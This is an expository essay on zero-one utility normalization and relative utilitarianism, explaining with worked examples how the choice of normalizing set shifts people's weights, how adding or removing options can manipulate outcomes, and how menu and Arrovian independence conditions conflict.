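# Zero-one utility normalization and the choice of option set

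## What zero-one normalization does and why it needs a set of options

Zero-one normalization puts different people's preferences on one numerical scale. Each person's least preferred option gets 0, the most preferred gets 1, and the remaining options fall in between according to how much the person likes them. Relative utilitarianism is the rule that adds up these numbers across people and ranks the options by their totals. Both belong to social choice theory, the part of economics that studies how to combine many people's preferences into one group ranking. Philosophers use the same arithmetic to weigh rival moral theories when it is unclear which is true.

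A person has a worst and a best option only relative to some set of options, called the normalizing set. The person's worst and best options in that set are the endpoints. People's preferences do not determine which set to use, so somebody has to choose it. The choice matters because the endpoints determine how much each person's preferences count in the total.

### Why raw utilities do not add up

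Economists usually measure preferences through lotteries. A lottery is any gamble with stated probabilities, such as a 25% chance of a day at the beach and a 75% chance of a day in a museum. Suppose a person can rank all such lotteries, and the ranking meets a few consistency conditions, such as having no cycles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that one can then give every option a number so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value, which is the average of its options' numbers weighted by their probabilities. Such numbers are called the person's von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities.

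Preferences over lotteries give more than a ranking of the options. If Ben finds the beach exactly as good as a coin toss between the museum and the cinema, then the beach must lie halfway between the other two on his utility scale. The lotteries don't determine where the scale starts or how large its unit is. Karni and Weymark (2024) note in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* that the utilities are unique only up to a positive affine transformation, which means that if *u* represents somebody's preferences, so does *a* + *bu*, for any number *a* and any positive number *b*. The Celsius and Fahrenheit scales are related in the same way.

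The choice of *a* and *b* doesn't affect one person's decisions. But *b* can affect the result when we add up several people's utilities, because each person has their own *b*. For example, Ana and Ben want to spend Saturday together and have three outings to choose from.

| | Museum | Cinema | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's utility | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Ben's utility | 140 | 100 | 120 |
| Raw total | 142 | 104 | 130 |

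The museum has the highest raw total. Multiplying Ana's numbers by 100 changes none of her preferences, but the totals become 340, 500 and 1,120, and the beach now has the highest.

List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, therefore treats a comparison between people as meaningful only if it stays true under every permissible rescaling of their utilities. "Ana's gain is three times Ben's loss" fails this test when each person's scale can be stretched independently. List quotes the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another, and that nobody could ever discover the difference if it ran in the same ratio in all directions.

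### The formula and the weights

Zero-one normalization removes *a* and *b* by pinning down two points on everybody's scale. Write *S* for the normalizing set. Person *i*'s normalized utility for an option *x* is then

$$n_i(x) = \frac{u_i(x) - \min_{y \in S} u_i(y)}{\max_{y \in S} u_i(y) - \min_{y \in S} u_i(y)}$$

Let *S* be the three outings. Ana's utilities run from 2 to 10, so subtracting 2 from each and dividing by 8 gives the museum 0, the cinema 0.25 and the beach 1. Ben's run from 100 to 140, which gives the museum 1, the cinema 0 and the beach 0.5. The totals are 1 for the museum, 0.25 for the cinema and 1.5 for the beach. Ana's inflated numbers (200, 400 and 1,000) give the same result, because the subtraction removes any *a* and the division cancels any *b*.

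One can read the normalized numbers as probabilities. Karni and Weymark define a person's normalized utility for *x* as the probability *p* at which the person finds *x* exactly as good as a gamble that gives the best option with probability *p* and the worst option otherwise. Ana's 0.25 for the cinema means she finds it as good as a gamble with a one-in-four chance of the beach and a three-in-four chance of the museum.

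Only the division affects the ranking. Call the difference between a person's highest and lowest utility in the normalizing set the range, *r*, and the lowest utility *m*. The total for an option *x* is

$$\sum_i n_i(x) = \sum_i \frac{u_i(x)}{r_i} - \sum_i \frac{m_i}{r_i}$$

The last sum is the same whichever option *x* is, so it shifts all totals equally. The rest is a weighted sum of the original utilities, in which each person's weight is one divided by his or her range. Ana's weight is 1/8 and Ben's is 1/40. In a move from the museum to the beach, Ana gains 8 units, which adds 8/8 = 1 to the total, and Ben loses 20 units, which subtracts 20/40 = 0.5. The beach's total is therefore 0.5 higher than the museum's.

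Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, obtains the same weights and observes that a change in somebody's unit brings a compensating change in the weight. Ana's weight therefore reflects the unit her utilities are measured in and does not make her five times as important as Ben. But if the normalizing set changes while both people's original numbers stay the same, the weights can change without any offsetting change in units. Adding an option that Ana likes more than her current best or less than her current worst widens her range, which lowers her weight and the influence of all her preferences.

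The formula is undefined for a person who is indifferent among all the options in the set, because the range is then 0. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, follow the usual convention and give such a person 0 for every option. Dhillon leaves the person out of the sum, which has the same effect. Any other constant would produce the same ranking, because adding the same amount to every total doesn't change their order. But under this convention, a person's influence jumps from none to the full 0-to-1 scale as soon as they have even a barely perceptible preference among the outings.

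### Relative utilitarianism and its counterpart in ethics

The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities if the group and its members all rank lotteries in the von Neumann-Morgenstern way, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. His theorem does not determine the weights. Börgers and Choo (2017) point out in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* that a planner could comply with it and still almost ignore people whose taste the planner considers bad. Relative utilitarianism sets the weights by counting everyone equally on the zero-one scale.

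Kenneth Arrow, whose impossibility theorem is the starting point of modern social choice theory, considered the rule in 1951, before it had its current name, and called it "extremely unsatisfactory". According to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2024), he objected that the result can depend on whether the set includes options plainly inferior to others in it.

Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens circulated a discussion paper in December 1993, and the published article, *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999), derives the rule from weakened versions of Arrow's axioms. The abstract opens with a quoted argument that one cannot claim one person's preference between two options is stronger than another's without knowing how each of them compares those options with others. Without the cinema, for example, Ana gives the beach 1 and the museum 0, Ben does the reverse, and the totals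 tie. A third person's vote would break the tie, however weak that person's preference was. With only two options, the rule is majority voting, so any information about the strength of preferences has to come from additional options.

In ethics the rule appears in work on moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral theory is correct. One popular proposal is to maximize expected choice-worthiness. For each option, one multiplies its choice-worthiness according to each theory (the strength of the reasons for choosing it) by one's credence in that theory, and adds the results. The difficulty about units then returns. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, give the example of halving average wellbeing in order to quadruple the population. This is wrong according to average utilitarianism, while failing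 to do it is wrong according to total utilitarianism, and it is hard to see how to even begin working out which wrong is greater.

In 2000, the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the highest degree of rightness available in a situation as equal across moral theories, and likewise the lowest. He called this the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. It is zero-one normalization applied to theories instead of people, with each theory's normalized values also multiplied by the credence in that theory. The normalizing set is the set of actions possible in the situation.

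### Four sets to choose from

Lockhart's choice is one of four main candidates. The normalizing set can be the menu, meaning the options people can actually choose in the decision at hand. It can also contain every possible outcome, including those nobody can bring about today, or all lotteries over outcomes. Or it can be a fixed reference set, a list drawn up in advance and applied to every decision. Suppose that in January Ana and Ben listed ten ways of spending a weekend, from cleaning the flat to a trip to Lisbon. Their endpoints then depend on the set as follows.

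| Normalizing set | Ana's worst and best | Ben's worst and best |
|---|---|---|
| The menu (today's three outings) | Museum, beach | Cinema, museum |
| The fixed reference set (the January list) | Cleaning, Lisbon | Cleaning, Lisbon |
| Every possible outcome | A fatal accident, the best life she could have | A fatal accident, the best life he could have |
| All lotteries | As in the row above if the outcomes are finite in number; otherwise there may be none | The same |

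These differences can change the decision. Suppose cleaning and Lisbon have utilities of −30 and 50 for Ana, and of 80 and 160 for Ben. Both people then have a range of 80 on the January list, so their weights are equal. The museum now scores 0.4 + 0.75 = 1.15 and the beach scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the museum wins, even though neither cleaning nor Lisbon is available on Saturday.

If the set includes every possible outcome, the differences among the three outings shrink to a tiny fraction of each person's range. The ranking still depends on the ratio between the two ranges, and therefore on how Ana and Ben feel about deaths and triumphs that nobody has proposed. By "possible", Peitler and Schlag mean all the alternatives conceivable within a given setting, which is narrower than everything that could ever happen to a person.

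A lottery's utility is an average of the utilities of its outcomes, so it always falls within their range. Adding lotteries over finitely many outcomes therefore leaves the highest and lowest utilities unchanged. Karni and Weymark use a set of this kind. With infinitely many outcomes, utility may have no upper limit, as when each extra year of good life adds the same amount. There is then no best option to assign the value 1, so the method requires bounded utility, meaning utility with finite upper and lower limits.

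Peitler and Schlag describe a 2019 proposal by the economist Yves Sprumont in which social preferences may depend on a reference set of relevant outcomes. Sprumont takes the set as given and does not explain how to choose it.

### What the rule is for

Which set is right depends partly on what one wants the numbers to do. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord distinguish three possible aims.

On a factual reading, the rule describes how strong people's preferences really are. Everyone then does equally well under their own best option and equally badly under their own worst. The philosopher Daniel Hausman defended a version of this in 1995. According to List, he held that if utility means the satisfaction of preferences, we are justified in assigning everyone 1 for full satisfaction and 0 for the bottom. Hausman did not think utility in this sense was what utilitarian welfare economics needs.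 The obvious difficulty for this reading is Jevons's thousandfold mind, since such a person would get the same 0 and 1 as everyone else.

A defender of zero-one normalization can accept that preferences differ in strength and still give everyone the same scale for fairness. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord mention the "utility monster", an imaginary person whose preferences are so intense that they would dominate any sum that counted them at their true strength. Someone who finds this unfair may deliberately scale the monster's utilities down. Karni and Weymark similarly justify their use of the rule as a normative judgement that treats people as having equal capacities for wellbeing even if they do not. They cite Lionel Robbins, who in 1938 based the assumption of equal capacity on ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration.

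There may also be no fact about how Ana's utilities compare with Ben's. Zero-one normalization can then serve as a convention that gives people a common scale for reaching an equitable agreement. Range voting, in which voters give each candidate a score between 0 and 1 and the highest total wins, can be interpreted this way. List similarly concludes that even if observation cannot settle comparisons between people, one can settle them without arbitrariness by giving certain states of affairs a normative significance. Zero-one normalization would be one way to do this, with each person's best and worst options as the significant states.

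A normalizing set that changes from one decision to the next is hardest to defend on the factual reading. Suppose Ana and Ben normalize over the menu. At first, her preference for the beach over the museum measures 1 and his opposite preference measures 0.5, so hers is twice as strong. Then a friend offers them a flat in Lisbon, and they notice their own flat needs cleaning. Adding these two options to the menu changes her measurement to 0.1 and his to 0.25, so his preference is now two and a half times as strong. Neither has changed their mind about the beach or the museum. As statements of fact, the two measurements contradict each other, which is why Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord hold that a normalization meant to describe how theories actually compare should stay the same across all decisions.

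Menu-based scales also give every decision a range of 1, so one decision can't matter more than another to the same person or theory. Yet the choice between lying and telling the truth, to use their example, might matter little to utilitarianism and a great deal to Kantianism.

Both objections are weaker if the aim is fairness. On the view that people deserve an equal say in each separate decision, the weights should change when the options change. The shift is even less surprising if normalization is treated as a convention. A voter who gives a mayoral candidate the top score is not claiming that this candidate would bring as much satisfaction as the one they scored highest in last week's club election.

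## How one extreme option changes everyone's weight

The reversal in Ana and Ben's Saturday plans follows from a general rule. Take the total for an option *x* and subtract the total for *y*. The terms that are the same for both options cancel, so relative utilitarianism ranks *x* above *y* exactly when

$$\sum_i \frac{u_i(x) - u_i(y)}{r_i} > 0$$

where *r* is again each person's range. The top of each fraction depends only on how that person feels about *x* and *y*. All other options affect the comparison only through the ranges.

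An added option therefore can't change the order of the existing ones unless it lies outside somebody's range. Peitler and Schlag call an option comparable if each person finds it exactly as good as some lottery over the other options, and adding a comparable option extends nobody's range. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a blog post about combining moral theories, points out that copies of existing options make no difference either. Nobody can therefore gain by adding duplicates, though they could if utilities were scaled by variance instead.

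When a new option widens only one person's range, everyone else's weight rises relative to that person's. Only the ratios between weights matter, so an option that doubled everyone's range would leave the order of the existing options unchanged.

If only one person's range grows, only that person's term shrinks in every comparison. So if two existing options swap places in the ranking, the one that person prefers must have dropped below the other.

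### A worked example

Ann, Ben and Cal run a small firm and have to choose an office. There are three sites, with the following utilities.

| | *x* | *y* | *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Ben | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Cal | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Normalized total | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

Everybody's utilities run from 0 to 10, so one gets the normalized values by dividing by 10. Site *y* wins narrowly.

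Now a fourth site, *z*, becomes available. It is worth 4 to Ann, 5 to Ben and −30 to Cal, who would have to commute for three hours. All three like *z* less than *w*. The values Ann and Ben give *z* lie within their existing ranges, so their normalized utilities for the other sites stay the same. Cal's range grows from 10 to 40. His normalized utility for *x* is now (4 + 30)/40 = 0.85, and for *w* it is 30/40 = 0.75.

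| | *x* | *y* | *w* | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cal | 0.85 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Normalized total | 1.85 | 1.6 | 2.25 | 0.9 |

Site *w* wins, and Cal's favourite, *y*, drops from first place to third. The new site comes last. Moving from *y* to *w* still adds 0.5 for Ann and 0.4 for Ben, a total of 0.9. Before, Cal lost a full point from that move, which outweighed their gain, but now he loses only 0.25.

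How bad does *z* have to be for Cal? Write *r* for his range. The lead of *w* over *y* is

$$\frac{5}{10} + \frac{4}{10} - \frac{10}{r} = 0.9 - \frac{10}{r}$$

This is positive once *r* exceeds 10/0.9, or about 11.1. The lead of *x* over *y* is 1 − 0.6 − 6/*r*, which is positive once *r* exceeds 15. Site *w* is ahead of *x* throughout, because *x* would overtake it only if Cal's range were below 8.

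| Cal's range | Utility of *z* for Cal | Order of the original sites |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 11.1 | −1.1 or higher | *y*, *w*, *x* |
| 11.1 to 15 | Between −5 and −1.1 | *w*, *y*, *x* |
| Above 15 | Below −5 | *w*, *x*, *y* |

A site only slightly worse for Cal than *w* is enough to cause the first reversal. Past the second threshold, the order is *w*, *x*, *y*, the same as if Cal were left out. Ann's and Ben's scores alone add up to 1.5 for *w*, 1 for *x* and 0.6 for *y*. Making *z* even worse for Cal doesn't change the order again.

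Cal's weight falls because somebody thought of *z*, a site that is bad for him. One could defend this result on the grounds that adding *z* gives us information about the strength of his preferences. His loss from getting *w* instead of *y* looked as large as any loss could be, but it is small compared with a three-hour commute. Dhillon and Mertens treat comparisons with other options as the only source of information about the strength of preferences, so it would be odd to ignore this one. But the list now includes a disaster for Cal and none for Ann or Ben, who might feel just as strongly about a three-hour commute of their own.

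### Wonderful options and missing options

An option that is wonderful for one person has the same effect. Suppose the fourth site is *v* instead of *z*. It is across the road from Cal's house and is worth 20 to him and 0 to both Ann and Ben. Cal's range is now 20, so his normalized utilities are 0.2 for *x*, 0.5 for *y*, 0 for *w* and 1 for *v*. The totals are 1.2 for *x*, 1.1 for *y*, 1.5 for *w* and 1 for *v*. Again *w* wins and *y* falls behind *x*. Cal gets his least preferred of the four sites because the list included one that he would have loved.

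A terrible option is unlikely to win because it gets 0 from the person who finds it terrible, but a wonderful one gets a full point from its admirer and might win. This difference matters to anyone who wants to exploit the two cases. If *v* were worth 4 to Ann and 5 to Ben, for example, its total would be 1.9 and Cal would get it.

Menton (2010), in *Normalized Range Voting Broadly Resists Control*, gives an election with the same structure. Fifteen voters score three candidates from 0 to 2, and the system stretches each ballot so that the voter's lowest score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 2. Seven voters give 2 points to *a* and none to the others. Four give 2 points to *b* and none to the others. The last four give 2 points to *c*, 1 to *b* and none to *a*. Candidate *a* wins with 14 points against 12 for *b* and 8 for *c*. If *c* withdraws, the last four ballots have a 1 for *b* and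 a 0 for *a*, and the system stretches the 1 to a 2, so *b* wins with 16 points to 14. Without the stretching, *a* would have won both times. Raising the maximum score doesn't help, since the same ballots still produce the same winners, according to *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026).

Adding options that favour a person can also hurt that person in a different way. In an early version of their paper, Peitler and Schlag discuss a worker and an employer who bargain over a wage. The set of possible agreements expands so that, for any given level of the employer's utility, the worker can get at least as much as before. The worker still ends up slightly worse off, because the sum of normalized utilities is now highest at a new agreement that gives the employer a large gain and the worker a small loss. In Cal's case, by contrast,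 the winning option was already available.

Removing options can narrow people's ranges and so raise their weights. If Ann, Ben and Cal drop *w* and *z* and choose only between *x* and *y*, Ann's range is still 10, but Ben's and Cal's shrink to 6. Ann gives a full point to *x*, Ben and Cal each give a full point to *y*, and *y* wins by 2 to 1. When *w* was also an option, *y* led *x* by only 0.2, and adding *z* put *y* behind by 0.25, even though nobody's utilities for *x* and *y* changed.

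### Who could exploit this

Suppose Ben draws up the list of sites. He likes *w* best but can see that *y* is going to win. He therefore adds *z*, which nobody wants, only to shrink the differences between Cal's normalized utilities for the other sites. Ann also gains when *w* wins instead, because *w* is worth 5 to her and *y* is worth 0.

The chair can also make *x* win by adding a site worth 4 to Ann, −30 to Ben and 3 to Cal, which all three like less than *x*. Ben's range grows to 40, and the totals become 2.15 for *x*, 1.9 for *y* and 1.5 for *w*. Since *y* wins on the original list, the chair can get any of the three sites chosen. The chair can also do this by removing a site, because a choice between two sites is a majority vote. In these votes *x* beats *w*, *w* beats *y* and *y* beats *x*, so the chair only has to drop the site that would beat their favourite.

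In principle, the chair can always set the ratios between people's weights freely by adding a single option that is everybody's worst and choosing how bad it is for each person. The added option scores 0, so it can't win. Gonczarowski and Segev note that the options that can come first under some choice of units are exactly the undominated ones, meaning those for which no other option or lottery is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. A chair free to choose the added option could therefore bring any undominated option to the top, if necessary in a tie.

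A real chair is limited by the sites that exist, but how tightly depends on the normalizing set. If the set is the menu, Ben has to find an actual office that the firm could rent. If the set is a list of relevant outcomes, he may only have to argue that *z* belongs on it. Peitler and Schlag raise this concern about Sprumont's proposal, warning that a planner who could handpick the reference set could justify nearly any decision.

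If others may add options too, Cal could retaliate by proposing a site worth −30 to Ann, −30 to Ben and 5 to himself. Everyone's range is then 40, so the weights are equal again and *y* is back in first place with 2.65 against 2.625 for *w*. The result now depends on who makes the last proposal.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggests that counting the worst possible outcome may also invite extortion. If an act that would be dreadful for Cal enters the normalizing set merely because someone could do it, his weight falls even if nobody does it. A commenter adds that any method that requires listing the possible actions is open to "adversarial enumeration", a worry that applies to AI systems as much as to committees.

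Computer scientists study the chair's power as "electoral control". In plain range voting, Menton notes, adding candidates can never turn an existing loser into the winner, because the existing scores stay the same. With normalization it can, but Menton proves that working out which candidates to add is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case once the numbers are large. He counts this as an advantage of normalization. It offers little protection to a group like Ann, Ben and Cal, because the result is about choosing from a given pool of spoiler candidates in a large election, and Ben can do the sums for four sites by hand.

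### How this differs from lying about one's utilities

Everyone in the example tells the truth. Cal finds *z* dreadful, and his favourite site loses because he says so. Misreporting is a separate problem, and people can do it without changing the list of sites. With the original three sites, Ben could claim that *y* is worth 4 to him instead of 6. The total for *y* would drop from 1.6 to 1.4, and *w* would win with 1.5.

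Small lies of this kind can change which option wins. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) uses an example with two people and three options to show that relative utilitarianism violates Arrow's independence. The first person's normalized utilities are 1, 0 and 0, and the second person's are 1/3, 1 and 0. The first option wins by 4/3 to 1. If the first person valued the second option at 1/2 instead of 0, the second option would win by 3/2 to 4/3. So if her true value for the second option is 1/2, she can make her favourite win by reporting 0.

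Zero-one normalization limits exaggeration. Ben gains nothing by multiplying all his numbers by 100, because dividing by his range cancels the factor. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) gives this as one reason to normalize, since people could otherwise overshadow the rest by reporting extremely high utilities. But the same division makes *z* damaging to Cal. One large number shrinks his other preferences, whether he deliberately misreports the value of an existing site or truthfully reports the value of a new one.

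The two problems also need different analyses. Sobel, in *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, studies people who divide up a stock of goods and may report any utility function of a standard shape. He shows that a constrained form of the equal-income market outcome, calculated from their true preferences, is an equilibrium of this game, so nobody can do better by changing only their own report. Under some conditions, every equilibrium in which nobody randomizes is of this kind. Misreporting can therefore still lead to an orderly outcome, but the players in this game can only choose what to report, so the result doesn't cover a chair who chooses the options.

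Adding options can create a motive to lie. Once *z* is on the list, Cal does better by pretending that *z* is no worse for him than *w*. If he reports 0 for *z* instead of −30, his range returns to 10 and *y* wins again. He doesn't risk getting *z*, because his normalized score for it is 0 either way and its total stays at 0.9.

### Leaving out dominated options

An obvious remedy is to ignore *z* when calculating the ranges, because everybody prefers *w*. *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation* calls the underlying condition "independence of Pareto dominated alternatives". It requires that removing dominated options not change the social choice.

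Gonczarowski and Segev build this into their version of the rule by taking each person's highest and lowest utility from the Pareto frontier, the set of all undominated options and lotteries. Dominated options still get a score, but they don't affect the scale. In the example, Cal's range goes back to 10, *y* wins with 1.6, and *z* gets 0.4 + 0.5 − 3 = −2.1. The scale also no longer depends on options such as "all the members of the society die", which some earlier theories needed to fix everybody's zero.

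Whether an option belongs in the normalizing set can depend on whether we compare it only with other options or also with lotteries. Suppose the fourth site is *q*, worth 6 to Ann, 5 to Ben and −30 to Cal. No single site is better than *q* for everyone, because Ann prefers *q* to *w* and Ben prefers it to *x*. But a lottery with a 30% chance of *x* and a 70% chance of *w* is worth 6.5 to Ann, 7 to Ben and 1.2 to Cal, so all three prefer it to *q*. A test that compares sites one by one would keep *q* in the normalizing set, but Gonczarowski and Segev's test would exclude it.

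The next example, *t*, is the fourth site with Ben's utility raised to 9. A lottery between *x* and *w* that is worth 6 to Ann must give *x* a probability of 20%, so Ben gets only 8. No lottery is at least as good as *t* for both of them, so *t* stays in the option set under either test. Compared with *w*, *t* gives Ann one more unit, Ben one less and Cal thirty less. It still widens Cal's range to 40 and comes last, with a total of 1.5.

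| Added site | Ann, Ben, Cal | Winner if no option is excluded | Winner if comparing with single options | Winner if comparing with lotteries too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *z* | 4, 5, −30 | *w* | *y* | *y* |
| *q* | 6, 5, −30 | *w* | *w* | *y* |
| *t* | 6, 9, −30 | *w* | *w* | *w* |
| *v* | 0, 0, 20 | *w* | *w* | *w* |

The remedy thus stops the crudest manipulation, in which the added option is worse for everyone than something already available. A chair can get round it by adding an option that is terrible for the opponent but a fairly good compromise for the others. The remedy gives no protection against an option like *v*, since a person's unique favourite is never dominated, and it does not stop the chair from removing undominated options. Gonczarowski and Segev's own independence axiom accordingly applies only when a change in the list leaves each person's best option and worst undominated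 outcome as good as they were.

Applying the remedy can take some work. When people share out objects without money, deciding whether a given person receives a given object in some efficient allocation is computationally intractable in general. Gonczarowski and Segev found a fast way to identify the worst object each person can receive in an efficient allocation, and normalizing that person's utilities requires only this object and their favourite.

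The exclusion also means that adding an option within everyone's range can change the order of the others, which can't happen under ordinary zero-one normalization. With *t* on the list, *w* wins. Suppose someone adds a fifth site, within everyone's range, worth 6.1 to Ann, 9.1 to Ben and 0 to Cal. Everybody prefers it to *t*, so *t* drops out of the calculation. Cal's range falls from 40 to 10, and *y* overtakes *w* and wins with 1.6, ahead of the new site's 1.52.

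## Two independence conditions that cannot both be kept

Adding the fifth site put *y* ahead of *w*, although nobody had changed their mind about either. Critics of such reversals often appeal to the "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but economists use this name for several conditions, and zero-one normalization can satisfy one while violating another.

Menu independence requires that if an option leaves the menu and nobody's preferences change, the social ranking of the remaining options stays the same. Arrow's independence applies when the menu is fixed and preferences change. If people change their minds only about options outside the menu, the social ranking of the options on the menu must stay the same.

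Peitler and Schlag state both conditions formally. Here *M* is the menu, *R* is everybody's preferences, and ≽(*M*, *R*) is the resulting social ranking of lotteries over the menu.

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Menu independence | If *M′* is part of *M*, then ≽(*M*, *R*) and ≽(*M′*, *R*) agree on *M′* |
| Arrow's independence | If *R* and *R′* agree on *M*, then ≽(*M*, *R*) and ≽(*M*, *R′*) are the same |

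If Ana and Ben normalize over their Saturday menu, the beach beats the museum by 1.5 to 1. Crossing out the cinema turns this into a tie, so menu independence fails. Arrow's independence still holds, because the formula uses only the utilities of options on the menu.

If they normalize over the January list instead, crossing out the cinema changes nothing, so menu independence holds. But suppose Ben reads a book about Lisbon that raises the value of a trip there from 160 to 320 for him. His range grows from 80 to 240, and the museum, which had won by 1.15 to 1, now loses by 0.65 to 0.67. Arrow's independence fails because a change in how much Ben values a trip they can't take on Saturday has changed their choice for that day.

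### The pairwise condition and Nash's condition

Much of the literature uses a stronger, pairwise condition, under which the social ranking of *x* and *y* may depend only on how each person ranks *x* against *y*. Peitler and Schlag call it "binary" independence and note that economists often equate it with Arrow's independence. Binary independence follows from Arrow's independence only if menu independence also holds.

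To see why, suppose people's preferences change from *R* to *R′*, but everybody still ranks *x* and *y* as before. By menu independence, the social ranking of *x* and *y* is the same on the full menu as on a menu of only *x* and *y*. The change from *R* to *R′* affects only rankings that involve options outside this short menu, so Arrow's independence requires the social ranking on it to stay the same. By menu independence, the social ranking of *x* and *y* on the full menu must then stay the same too.

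The pairwise condition discards all information about the strength of preferences. If Ana prefers the beach to the museum, she prefers any lottery that gives the beach a higher probability, whether her preference is strong or weak. Her choices among lotteries over just these two outings therefore reveal only which one she likes better. Arrow's independence lets the planner also use her choices among lotteries over the whole menu, which give information about strength when the menu has three or more options.

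In the two-person example from *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, the winner changed when the first person's value for the second option rose from 0 to 1/2. This violates the pairwise condition, but it doesn't violate Arrow's independence as defined here, because the second option was on the menu.

Arrow assumed menu independence without listing it among his axioms, by taking the choice from every menu to follow a single social ranking of all alternatives. According to Peitler and Schlag, only one earlier paper pointed this out, by the economist Amartya Sen in 1993. Sen gave up menu independence but replaced Arrow's independence with the pairwise condition, and the impossibility returned. Giving up menu independence therefore avoids the impossibility only if the other independence condition is about whole menus.

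John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining also contains an axiom called independence of irrelevant alternatives. It says that if the parties would settle on a certain agreement, they should still settle on it when some of the other possible agreements become unavailable. The parties' preferences stay the same and only the set of agreements shrinks. Peitler and Schlag accordingly call Nash's axiom a menu condition, equivalent to menu independence, in an early version of their paper. But it is slightly narrower, because it constrains only the winning agreement and not the order of the others.

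Menu-based normalization violates Nash's axiom too. In the office example, *w* won while *z* was on the list and lost once *z* was removed, even though *w* was available both times. Menu-based normalization therefore satisfies "independence of irrelevant alternatives" in Arrow's sense but not in Nash's.

### Why the conditions conflict

Peitler and Schlag want a social ranking to meet three demands besides the two independence conditions:

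- Rationality: the social ranking of lotteries satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, as each person's ranking does.
- Strong Pareto: if everyone finds *x* at least as good as *y*, so does the planner, and if somebody also strictly prefers *x*, so does the planner.
- Anonymity: if people swap preferences with one another, the social ranking stays the same.

Their first proposition is that no rule meets all three demands and both independence conditions. A short proof needs only Ana, Ben and the three outings. Any other people can be assumed to be indifferent among all outings.

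1. The two independence conditions together give the pairwise condition. The social ranking of the museum and the cinema, for example, depends only on which of the two Ana prefers and which Ben prefers.
2. By anonymity, it makes no difference who prefers which. Each pair of outings therefore has one fixed verdict for every case in which Ana and Ben disagree about it. Either one particular outing always wins, or the two always tie.
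3. Suppose these verdicts rank the museum at least as high as the cinema, and the cinema at least as high as the beach. Now let Ana's order be cinema, beach, museum, and Ben's beach, museum, cinema. They disagree about the museum and the cinema, and also about the cinema and the beach, so both verdicts apply and the museum must rank at least as high as the beach. But both of them prefer the beach to the museum, so strong Pareto requires the beach to rank higher.
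4. The verdicts therefore can't put the cinema between the other two outings. When Ana and Ben disagree, it must either beat both or lose to both. The same argument applies to the museum and to the beach.
5. There are three outings, and each must either beat both others or lose to both. So at least two of them must do the same. But two outings can't beat each other, and they can't both lose to each other either.

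Utilities play no part after the first step, which explains why richer information about preferences doesn't help. Arrow's original theorem used only people's rankings as input. Börgers and Choo report that Sen showed in 1970 that adding people's preferences over lotteries doesn't avoid the impossibility, and that Kalai and Schmeidler (1977) and Hylland (1980) proved stronger versions of his result. Relative utilitarianism must therefore violate one of the two conditions, whatever the normalizing set.

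The proof assumes that people's preferences are the planner's only evidence. A planner who could measure on a common scale how much each outing matters to Ana and to Ben could add up the measurements. Nobody's weight would then depend on a set of options, and neither removing an option nor changing preferences about unavailable ones would affect the ranking of the rest. The dilemma therefore arises from the lack of a common unit, which is the problem normalization was supposed to solve.

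Peitler (2024), in *Ethical Concerns in Economics*, describes Arrow's theorem as a conflict between menu independence, which he regards as a criterion of rationality, and the ethical demand that no single person dictate the result. Kretz and Puppe (2025), in *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions*, work with choices instead of rankings, recording which options are acceptable choices from each menu. They find that Arrow-style impossibilities depend on how consistent these choices have to be across menus.

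One can also believe that only people's wellbeing matters and still reject menu independence. Nebel (2024) formulates this belief as the view that what one may choose from a menu depends only on how well off each person would be under each of its options. This view allows the ranking of options to vary from menu to menu.

### Comparable options

Peitler and Schlag keep rationality, strong Pareto and anonymity, and weaken one independence condition at a time. To do so, they use comparable options to distinguish harmless changes in the option set from harmful ones. An option is comparable if each person finds it exactly as good as some lottery over the other options, so it extends nobody's range. The lottery may differ from person to person.

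Suppose Ana and Ben could also go on a picnic, worth 9 to her and 135 to him. Ana finds it as good as a lottery with a 7/8 chance of the beach and a 1/8 chance of the museum. Ben finds it as good as a lottery with a 7/8 chance of the museum and a 1/8 chance of the cinema. The picnic is therefore comparable to the three outings. It scores 0.875 for each of them, for a total of 1.75, and wins. The other totals stay the same, so a comparable option can win without changing how the others rank.

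The weakened form of menu independence requires that removing comparable options from the menu not change the social ranking of the rest. It allows the ranking to change if a removed option was uniquely best or worst for someone.

The weakened form of Arrow's independence requires the social ranking of the menu to stay the same when someone changes their mind about options outside it, provided that those options are comparable to all the others both before and after the change. Ben's new enthusiasm for Lisbon may therefore affect the ranking if Lisbon is his best possible outcome, but not if he could imagine something better all along.

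### The two theorems

*A* is the set of all possible alternatives, including those on the menu *M*, and *n* is the number of people. Both theorems require *A* to contain at least 2*n* + 4 alternatives, which is 8 for Ana and Ben and 10 for a group of three. The menu itself can be much smaller.

The first theorem keeps Arrow's independence in full and weakens menu independence. A rule then satisfies all five axioms if and only if it is relative utilitarianism with the menu *M* as the normalizing set. Peitler and Schlag call this rule menu-contingent utilitarianism.

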